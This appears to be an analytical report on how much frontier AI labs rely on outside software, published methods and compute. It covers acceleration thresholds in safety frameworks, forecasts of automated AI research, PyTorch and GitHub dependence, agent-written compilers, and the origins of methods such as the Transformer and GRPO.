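None of these figures covers the whole field. Anthropic's 80% is a share of the code merged at Anthropic, so it excludes any open-source libraries that this code calls but other people wrote. The survey and the workday figures cover only Anthropic employees. Adding up the same figures for all the frontier laboratories would still not cover the field, because universities and volunteer projects may have gained much less from AI. They could not use the internal model behind the answer of 12 times, and few of them could afford to run as many agents.

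### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Frontier companies have written safety frameworks that call for extra precautions once AI speeds up or automates enough of the research, but the frameworks differ in whose research they mean. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose latest version took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold of dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of AI research, not growth in computing power or other inputs.

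The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries in the table come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Framework | Threshold | Whose research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | One company's progress, as Cotra applies it |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | One company's staff |
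| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI's ability, or the pace of model generations, with OpenAI's own as the example |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | People have used the AI to speed up AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | General AI progress |
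| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | The AI can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost | One company's staff |

The difference matters if a model helps outsiders more than its maker. Suppose a company sells a model that doubles the output of university researchers but barely helps its own staff, who already have better tools. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold could apply, but OpenAI's "High" threshold would not. A threshold for general progress is also harder to use, because public benchmarks can show that AI as a whole is improving faster, but no company has the records to show that its own model is the reason.

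Anthropic is now close to its threshold or past it. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The week METR published the review, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

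METR's ratio doesn't settle this. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with a period that included a slow stretch, so a doubling of METR's baseline may be less than a doubling of the policy's. The policy also requires that the acceleration come from AI and not from other inputs, such as ideas and software from outside Anthropic. To apply this condition strictly, Anthropic would have to know how much of its acceleration came from the rest of the field.

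### From one company to a forecast

Cotra and the AI Futures Project both took METR's result as a reason to expect automation much sooner. Cotra's argument is that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two times. A model's capability grows through training compute and through better software, the improvements that Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Write $c$ for the yearly growth that comes from compute and $s$ for the growth from software. If total growth doubles while $c$ stays the same, software has to speed up by a factor of

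$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

This is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as software and 3 if it contributes as much, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, so that software progress is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{compute}}$. If the amount of computing is fixed, speeding up progress 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at a factor of perhaps 10, as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work each day. She notes that this is close to the factor of 12 in the staff's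 own polls. If such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

This calculation assumes that all software progress comes from Anthropic's own staff and experiments. Suppose instead that 30% of it used to come from outside, and that total software progress is now 2.5 times as fast. If the outside contribution hasn't changed, the company's own research must have sped up 3.1 times, and squaring this gives a labour factor of 9.9. If outside work has also sped up 2.5 times, the labour factor is 6.25, and if outside work is four times as fast, the labour factor is only about 3.4. These figures leave out the correction for harder ideas, but they show that Cotra's conclusion about the researchers is quite sensitive to the outside contribution, which METR's index does not measure.

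The AI Futures Project put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given a chance of less than 4% that AI would speed up progress this much by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then estimated by several methods when a company will have the Superhuman AI Researcher described earlier:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
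| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the self-reported gains in labour exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

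The group's overall forecast of 2027 assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down much. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, but they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

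Several of the rows depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The last row assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, it raised the pace by a factor of only 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. The lower end of METR's range would therefore give little reason to revise anybody's forecast.

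Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share of the credit. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is concerned with R&D compute, which researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more of it for them. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

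$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and R&D compute grew by the same factor, labour would deserve 55% of the credit, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI would then have raised the pace about 1.4 times, not 1.7.

Tadepalli's point is more serious for the field than for Anthropic. One company can get more R&D compute by outbidding others for chips, which speeds up its progress and may slow theirs. All the laboratories together can't do this, since they can only use the chips that exist. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from a larger share of the world's computing power, that acceleration would be weak evidence of how fast AI research in general can go.

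Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation is probably nearer than he had thought, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's result is strong evidence about the first step. On the second, he thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power must stop the loop, but computing power could still become the limit a little later. Progress might also slow if many new algorithms work only at larger scales of training. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

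According to Davidson, anyone who accepts that progress has become faster must become more confident in at least one of the three steps. That is right for the field as a whole, but a single laboratory can also speed up because it receives more useful work from outside, even if every step of its own loop is as weak as before. This may not matter much for forecasts of the first Superhuman AI Researcher, because the company can keep using outside work until it builds one. It matters more afterwards, if the outsiders are still humans working at their old speed while the company's AI researchers need new ideas ten times as fast.

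## PyTorch, CUDA and GitHub: software that laboratories did not write

A laboratory takes software as well as ideas from outside, and no training run could start without some of that software. A researcher usually describes a model in a framework, a large collection of ready-made code for building models and working out how each parameter should change. The framework calls libraries that do the arithmetic on the chips, and everything runs under an operating system. Once the model is finished, serving software runs it for users. Programmers keep the code on a code host, a website where they store their changes and run automatic tests on them.

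| Software | Who maintains it | Terms | Known use by laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, an operating system | Thousands of developers, many of them on company payrolls | Open source | Standard on large training clusters |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, with libraries such as cuBLAS | Nvidia | Mostly closed, free to use on Nvidia's chips | OpenAI and DeepSeek, which wrote its own replacement for cuBLAS |
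| PyTorch, a framework | Company engineers and volunteers, under the PyTorch Foundation | Open source | OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic |
| JAX, a framework | Mainly Google | Open source | Google, Anthropic |
| vLLM, serving software | Company engineers and volunteers, under the PyTorch Foundation | Open source | DeepSeek, as the starting point for its own software |
| GitHub, a code host | Microsoft | Hosted service | OpenAI, which is working on an alternative |

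Laboratories publish little about this software. Anthropic named PyTorch and JAX in its 2024 model card for Claude 3, and Google named JAX in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models. Google designs its own AI chips and writes the software that connects JAX to them, so it needs CUDA much less than OpenAI does.

If a supplier stops work, what a laboratory keeps depends on how the software was supplied. The laboratory can copy, read and change open-source code. DeepSeek said in April 2025 that its serving software had begun as an early copy of vLLM and, after more than a year of changes, differed greatly from it. An installed copy of closed software continues to run, but the laboratory can't read the source code or repair it. It can only write a replacement, as DeepSeek did for Nvidia's matrix library. A hosted service such as GitHub leaves the laboratory with less. Git, the open-source program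 underneath GitHub, normally puts a project's full history on every programmer's machine, so the code would survive. But the logins, code reviews and automatic tests run on GitHub's computers and would stop if GitHub did.

### Who maintains PyTorch

PyTorch began at Meta, which handed it to a new foundation in 2022. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the first governing board consisted of AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. These companies sell chips or computing time, or train models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no seat. The board oversees the foundation, while PyTorch's maintainers set their own process for making technical decisions (PyTorch Foundation).

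In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation admitted 16 new members, supported four releases of PyTorch, and took in vLLM and two projects, DeepSpeed and Ray, that help spread work over many machines. Nine more members had joined by February 2026, including Carnegie Mellon and Monash universities (PyTorch Foundation). In September 2026, two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and the chipmaker Cambricon, each gained a seat on the foundation's board and another on its technical advisory council, according to Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties*. Weights & Biases counted more than 2,400 individual contributors to PyTorch around the time of the handover, though such counts include people who fixed a single line.

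How much of this work comes from outside therefore depends on the laboratory. Meta and Google pay some of the people who improve PyTorch, while OpenAI and DeepSeek get the results for free. If Meta dismissed its technical staff in a real version of Cotra's test, part of PyTorch's upkeep would stop for everyone, unless Meta's AIs took it over and Meta continued to publish their work. One laboratory's automation can thus reduce what another receives from outside, which the worked example treated as fixed.

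### If outside maintenance stopped

If all outside work on PyTorch ended tonight, tomorrow's training runs would go on as before, because every laboratory has a copy. Problems would arise when something other than PyTorch changed.

New chips are probably the largest problem, because fast code often fits only one generation of hardware. VibeTensor, an experimental framework from Nvidia, includes a routine for combining results from several chips. It works only on the Blackwell generation and needs CUDA 13 or later. Somebody has to rewrite and retune such routines for the next generation. The laboratory's agents could adapt its copy of PyTorch, but they would still need Nvidia's software for the new chip.

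Security would get worse more gradually. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that defenders now have more trouble patching vulnerabilities than finding them. A frozen copy of PyTorch would keep every vulnerability that anyone discovered in it. A laboratory could patch its own copy, but if the vulnerability were in a closed Nvidia library, it would have to wait for Nvidia to patch the library or isolate the library from attackers.

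The laboratory would also have to keep its programs compatible with one another. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. A human still noticed the problem and chose to hand it over, but the example suggests that agents can already do some of the upkeep.

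Sharing makes this upkeep cheaper. Suppose the whole framework takes $M$ engineer-years of maintenance a year, and $N$ organisations split the work evenly. A laboratory on its own can drop everything it doesn't use, such as support for other companies' chips, and maintain only a fraction $f$ of the framework. Its yearly cost is then

$$\frac{M}{N}\ \text{(shared)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad fM\ \text{(alone)}$$

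With invented values of 1,000 engineer-years, ten organisations and a fraction of 20%, the laboratory's work rises from 100 engineer-years to 200. A company with thousands of capable agents could presumably do the extra work. But if all ten organisations worked separately, they would spend 2,000 engineer-years on work that used to take 1,000, and a university might not be able to do its share at all.

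### Automated work on a shared service

GitHub shows how automation at some organisations can affect the rest. Programmers pushed nearly a billion commits, or saved sets of code changes, in 2025, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse*. Anthropic gives a rate of 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, for mid-2026, but Willison (2026) had already quoted that figure from GitHub's chief operating officer on 4 April. By August the rate was 2.9 billion a month, or more than 650 million a week, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

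The fourteenfold jump from 2025 is probably overstated. A billion commits a year averages about 19 million a week, but Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) quotes a count of 27.7 million a week in late September 2025 for public commits alone, so the yearly figures may not count the same things. Public commits then roughly doubled by mid-March. GitHub's total, which rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August, is better evidence of growth because both figures come from the same series.

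It is less clear how much of this comes from agents. In March, only about 5% of public commits carried a mark from an AI coding tool. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes private projects and agents that leave no mark. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, blamed the load on agents and raised the company's goal from ten times its capacity to thirty times, according to *Ninety Million Pull Requests* by Basil's Workshop.

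On 17 August GitHub failed for 7 hours and 47 minutes because a critical component in a data centre could not handle a new peak in traffic. As engineers restored the service, programs automatically retried their failed requests to GitHub's coding assistant, which added more traffic. GitHub had by then installed more than 3 million additional processor cores, and in June Microsoft had reportedly turned to its rival Amazon for capacity (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*). Even so, *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents of degraded service in October.

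OpenAI decided to reduce its dependence on GitHub by building a replacement, as Palazzolo and Holmes (2026) first reported in March in *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions*, outages had stopped OpenAI's engineers from committing code for up to several hours at a time, and the replacement was months from completion.

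These losses are irritating but small. Even a laboratory that could do nothing during the August outage would have lost about 1% of the month. If its agents worked ten times as fast as people, it would lose ten times as much work in those hours, but still about 1% of the month's total. The strain matters more for the field, because a large laboratory can build its own code host, while a volunteer project has to put up with the traffic from everyone else's agents.

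### Replacements written by agents

One could reply that a fully automated laboratory would not need outside software, because its agents could write their own. Agents have already built several large programs of this kind.

VibeTensor, which Xu, Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, is the closest case to a replacement for PyTorch. People set the requirements and priorities but did not review individual changes. AI agents wrote the code, compiled it, compared its results with PyTorch's and kept the changes that passed.

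Agents have also written compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language without internet access. It can compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Six months later, *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) reported another compiler, written by a system called Genesis. Genesis gives short-lived agents small parts of a project and saves only the changes that pass its checks, so the work can continue after any one agent finishes.

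The largest of the four projects is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner, Bun's co-founder and now an Anthropic employee, used Claude to do the translation.

| Project | Size, time and model cost | People's part | Existing work it relied on | Known defects |
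|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTensor | 202,000 lines with tests; two months; no published cost | Requirements and priorities | PyTorch as a reference; Linux and CUDA | 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch; many functions missing |
| Claude's C compiler | 100,000 lines; two weeks; just under $20,000 | Design goals, tests and working environment | Test suites; GCC, an established compiler | Slow output; unreliable assembler and linker |
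| Genesis's C compiler | 250,000 lines; over 120 hours; $44 | The system that organises the agents | Published compiler tests | Failed some of the tests |
| Bun in Rust | A million lines; 11 days; about $165,000 | One expert engineer, who set the rules and directed the agents | 535,496 lines of Zig and a large test suite | 19 new faults, since fixed; 4% of the code outside Rust's usual memory checks |

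VibeTensor isn't yet a substitute for PyTorch. Once, a model's training error began to grow only after many steps, because the agents' code had reused memory without clearing it. Tests of single operations had missed this bug. Xu and colleagues also describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work well alone combine into something slow. For instance, a lock that prevented conflicts between calculations also made unrelated calculations wait for each other. Some separate routines were faster than PyTorch's. One for attention ran 1.54 times as fast in one setting, but only 0.67 times as fast in another. With four chips, VibeTensor processed about 1.7 times as much data as with one. A frontier laboratory has to train on many thousands of chips, and at that rate most of their capacity would be wasted.

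But VibeTensor dates from January, and agents have improved a lot since then. The first of the two compilers cost $20,000 in February and the second cost $44 in August, which suggests that the price is falling fast. The comparison is rough, since the projects used different tests and a much cheaper model wrote the second compiler. Quality is harder to compare. Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner judged Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations off, and late in the project new features often broke old ones.

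Bun's Rust rewrite is the strongest evidence that agents can produce software fit for daily use. Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code in June. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. However, Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that success required an engineer who knew the project very well and tests good enough to trust.

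*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, by msuiche, describes an operating-system kernel modelled on that of Windows. It starts up in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer. Running a real cluster would also require software for its network, storage and chips. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) let Claude work on a browser for seven weeks. By then, the browser could display a post on X.

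### What the agents could copy from

Most of these projects had human-made software to check against. For example, when Carlini's 16 agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the files and Claude's compiler handle the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the agents could narrow down which of those files were responsible. Each agent could then work on a different fault, but only because a correct compiler already existed.

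This objection to the reply is weaker than it may seem. GCC, PyTorch and their tests belong to the stock, so a laboratory could keep a fixed version of PyTorch and check a replacement against it for years. PyTorch's results on an old chip would also help to check new code on the next one, because the results should be nearly the same, and timing the code is enough to compare speed. Agents are good at work with such clear measures of success. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without changing its results. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that this doesn't translate into an equal speed-up of real training.

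Agents can find faults in the software they copy. Luu's *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of the database Postgres whose tests uncovered several bugs in Postgres itself. Luu adds that almost all such rewrites are poor, so a laboratory would still need a way to identify the good ones.

The stock of existing software is less useful for design. An old version of PyTorch can show whether a new one multiplies matrices correctly, but not which features researchers will want in three years, or whether they should use something quite different. Inventing a language such as TileLang, which DeepSeek used where plain PyTorch was too slow, is closer to research than to maintenance, and the compilers and translations above provide little evidence about whether agents can do it.

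Another reason CUDA is harder to replace than PyTorch is that its lowest layers control the chip directly, and Nvidia doesn't publish everything a programmer would need to rewrite them. Agents can write new matrix routines on top of CUDA, and they might work out the missing details of the lower layers by experiment. A laboratory might also switch to chips with more open software. Even VibeTensor, which came from Nvidia, can't be built without CUDA.

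### Dependence or purchase

Every firm buys things that other people make, so a laboratory's need for outside software doesn't by itself refute a claim of full automation. GitHub is the clearest example of an ordinary purchase, since it sells much the same service to banks and game studios, and a laboratory that dislikes it can set up its own. Linux is similar but available for free. If OpenAI's research continued at the same pace without its researchers, few people would say it wasn't automated just because someone at Microsoft still repaired servers.

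A contractor who writes training code for a single laboratory is more like the vendor in the worked example, whose staff still did the laboratory's research. Some cases fall in between, such as when a vendor's engineers spend months adapting a new chip's software to one customer's model. A laboratory that claimed full automation would have to say how much of this help it still used.

The answer is different for the field as a whole, because Nvidia's programmers contribute to AI progress even if the laboratories download their software for free. Suppose every frontier laboratory had replaced its research staff, but Nvidia still needed several thousand people to write the software for each new generation of chips. AI research as a whole would still need humans, even though each laboratory could truthfully call its own research automated. PyTorch's human maintainers would show that the field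 still needs humans only if progress would slow without them, and it would not slow if agents could do their work equally well.

A laboratory that claims it can manage with only the existing stock of outside software must also count the work of maintaining it. If maintenance took 10% of its agents' time, and research slowed in proportion, the loss would be well within Cotra's allowance of 25%. A new chip could put the laboratory at a much greater disadvantage. If the chip were twice as fast as the old one and the laboratory's agents couldn't write the low-level software for it, a rival with Nvidia's help would get twice as much computing from every chip it bought.

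## Published research: residual connections, the Transformer and GRPO

Ideas spread more easily than software because a rival can use a method after reading about it, and nobody has to maintain the description. Residual connections, the Transformer and GRPO came from three different companies, and each reached competitors through a published paper.

### Residual connections

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. In 2015, researchers in image recognition wanted deeper stacks, but beyond a certain depth the networks made more errors, even on their training images. This was puzzling because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one if the additional layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

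At Microsoft Research, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, let the input of each block of layers skip the block and added it to the block's output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

The block then has to learn only the correction $F(x)$, which can be close to zero. Without the shortcut, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate (28.5%) than an 18-layer one (27.9%). Adding the shortcut lowered the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0%.

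Google's image researchers took up the idea within about two months. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports that the researchers could train very deep networks without residual connections, but much faster with them. Google built residual connections into the Transformer in 2017, and language models have had them ever since. The Hyper-Connections in DeepSeek-V4 are a more general version of residual connections. With a single signal and all three matrices set to 1, their rule becomes $X_{l+1} = X_l + F_l(X_l)$, the 2015 equation. A count of papers on language alone would miss this contribution from image research, which is one reason estimates of the returns to research are unreliable.

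At about the same time, other researchers published highway networks, which have similar shortcuts with learned gates. Language models might therefore have ended up with something like residual connections even if Microsoft had kept its version secret.

### The Transformer

Most translation systems of the time were recurrent, which means that they read a sentence one word after another and couldn't work on all of it at once. Many also used attention as an addition. At Google, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone. Each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. With the lists for all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the computation is

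$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores every token's query against every token's key. Dividing these scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. A chip can do all this for every token at once.

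The larger of Google's two models trained for 3.5 days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English–German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the Transformer began to appear in most leading language systems by 2018. OpenAI had no part in the invention, but within twelve months, in June 2018, it released its first GPT model, which is also a Transformer. Nearly all large language models now build on the Transformer.

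### GRPO

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it try tasks and rewarding good attempts. A common algorithm, PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, needs a second model to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can tell an unusually good answer from an easy question. This second model is typically about as large as the one in training. DeepSeek's researchers did without it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

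$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer scores about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the others less so. With groups of 64 answers, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

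GRPO spread widely only after DeepSeek used it for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. By March, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) had described SWE-RL, in which researchers at Meta used GRPO to train a model to fix software faults. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. It uses DAPO, a later variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, because their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

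GRPO was thus public for almost a year before a strong model drew attention to it. Outsiders supply descriptions of methods and also evidence that the methods work in large models, which can be as useful as the descriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use GRPO.

The GRPO paper is also hard to classify as work from inside or outside a laboratory, because three of its four core contributors were DeepSeek interns who were also affiliated with Tsinghua or Peking University.

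### A university method in frontier models

FlashAttention, published in 2022 by researchers mainly at Stanford University, is a faster way to compute attention. The full table of attention weights for a long text is very large, and moving it in and out of a chip's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. OpenAI used it for the gpt-oss models and Meta used it for Llama 3.

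Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the developers of FlashAttention used hardware with only about the capacity of two or three Nvidia H100 chips. The method gives mathematically the same result as ordinary attention, so a company doesn't have to train a large model to find out whether it makes the company's models worse. It only has to check that the code is correct and fast on its own machines.

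### Counting the sources of progress

Barnett listed 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on (pretraining is the long first stage of training). He classified 29 as coming from industry and 7 from universities. Besides FlashAttention, the university methods include AdamW, byte-pair encoding (which cuts text into tokens) and RMSNorm (which keeps signals inside the model at a steady size).

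"Industry" here, though, includes companies other than the one that trained the model. DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of the methods, and 12 of them came from outside DeepSeek, 9 from other companies and 3 from universities. Barnett notes that developers are more likely to cite their own work, so the true outside share may be higher. But he had to leave out closed models, whose developers may well do more of their research themselves, and he didn't cover the later stages of training, where methods such as GRPO are used.

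A count also treats every method as equally valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each one contributes. An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To explain this reduction, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components individually reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. The separate reductions, including the one from the Transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

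They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before it, grows with the amount of computation. The other large gain came from DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, which corrected an OpenAI rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains are:

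| Change | Saving in computation | Share of the total gain | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% | Google, 2017 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% | DeepMind, 2022 |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% | Many companies and universities |

The savings multiply to about 3,360 times, so each change's share is calculated from the logarithm of the total. Two changes that matter more at larger scale make up 88% of the gain, and both came from companies with a lot of computing power, which supports the view that universities contribute little. But both changes came from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which could use them only because Google and DeepMind published them.

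The result also means that efficiency can improve using the existing stock of ideas, without a flow of new ones. If a company trains a Transformer with more computation every year and changes nothing else, its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves every year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. If much of past progress was of this kind, a laboratory could keep making such progress from the existing stock for as long as it could buy more chips.

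These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out in its review of the evidence that the results are extended over five more orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also don't cover better training data, which Epoch AI thinks is important. Capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than changes that depend on scale.

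Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by trying every combination of a set of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were also small, and small models probably benefit more from carefully selected data than large ones do. They add that many design changes, including FlashAttention, were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test with small runs can't detect.

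If data is the main source of progress, the most important outsiders may be the people who produce and check training data for vendors such as Surge AI, rather than people who write papers. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Nobody has published a breakdown of progress that covers papers, data and a laboratory's own secret methods together.

### Ideas that fail at frontier scale

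Thousands of papers propose improvements to language models, and a frontier laboratory probably uses very few of them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A university that can train only small models can't tell which of its ideas will fail at large scale.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a series of papers that modify or reinterpret GRPO, such as *It takes two: Your GRPO is secretly DPO*. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) presents another variant. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it for 11 hours and 16 minutes averaged 55.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% with plain GRPO. DeepSeek-V4's largest model has about a thousand times as many parameters,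 and the gain might shrink or vanish at that size. Even at the small scale, an earlier variant called GRPO-CARE beat plain GRPO by only half a point when the model had one try at each problem, and fell 1.1 points behind when it had four.

Small tests can also understate an idea's value. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. An idea whose advantage grows more steeply could look useless in a university's small test and never be published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Large companies' ability to run larger tests helps explain why.

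The cost of research is also rising. In Barnett's data, the computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will require hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. But researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods, including the Transformer, with eight H100s or fewer. Google had far more computing power than it needed to invent the Transformer, so its researchers may have mattered as much as its chips.

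Paper counts therefore overstate how much a laboratory takes from outside, but by an unknown amount. The scale objection is strong against changes that alter what a model learns, such as a new reward or architecture, but weak against methods like FlashAttention, which compute the same result faster. A quarter of Barnett's 36 methods needed almost no computation to develop, mostly because they too were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some needed many chips for a short test.

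### What academics and company researchers expect

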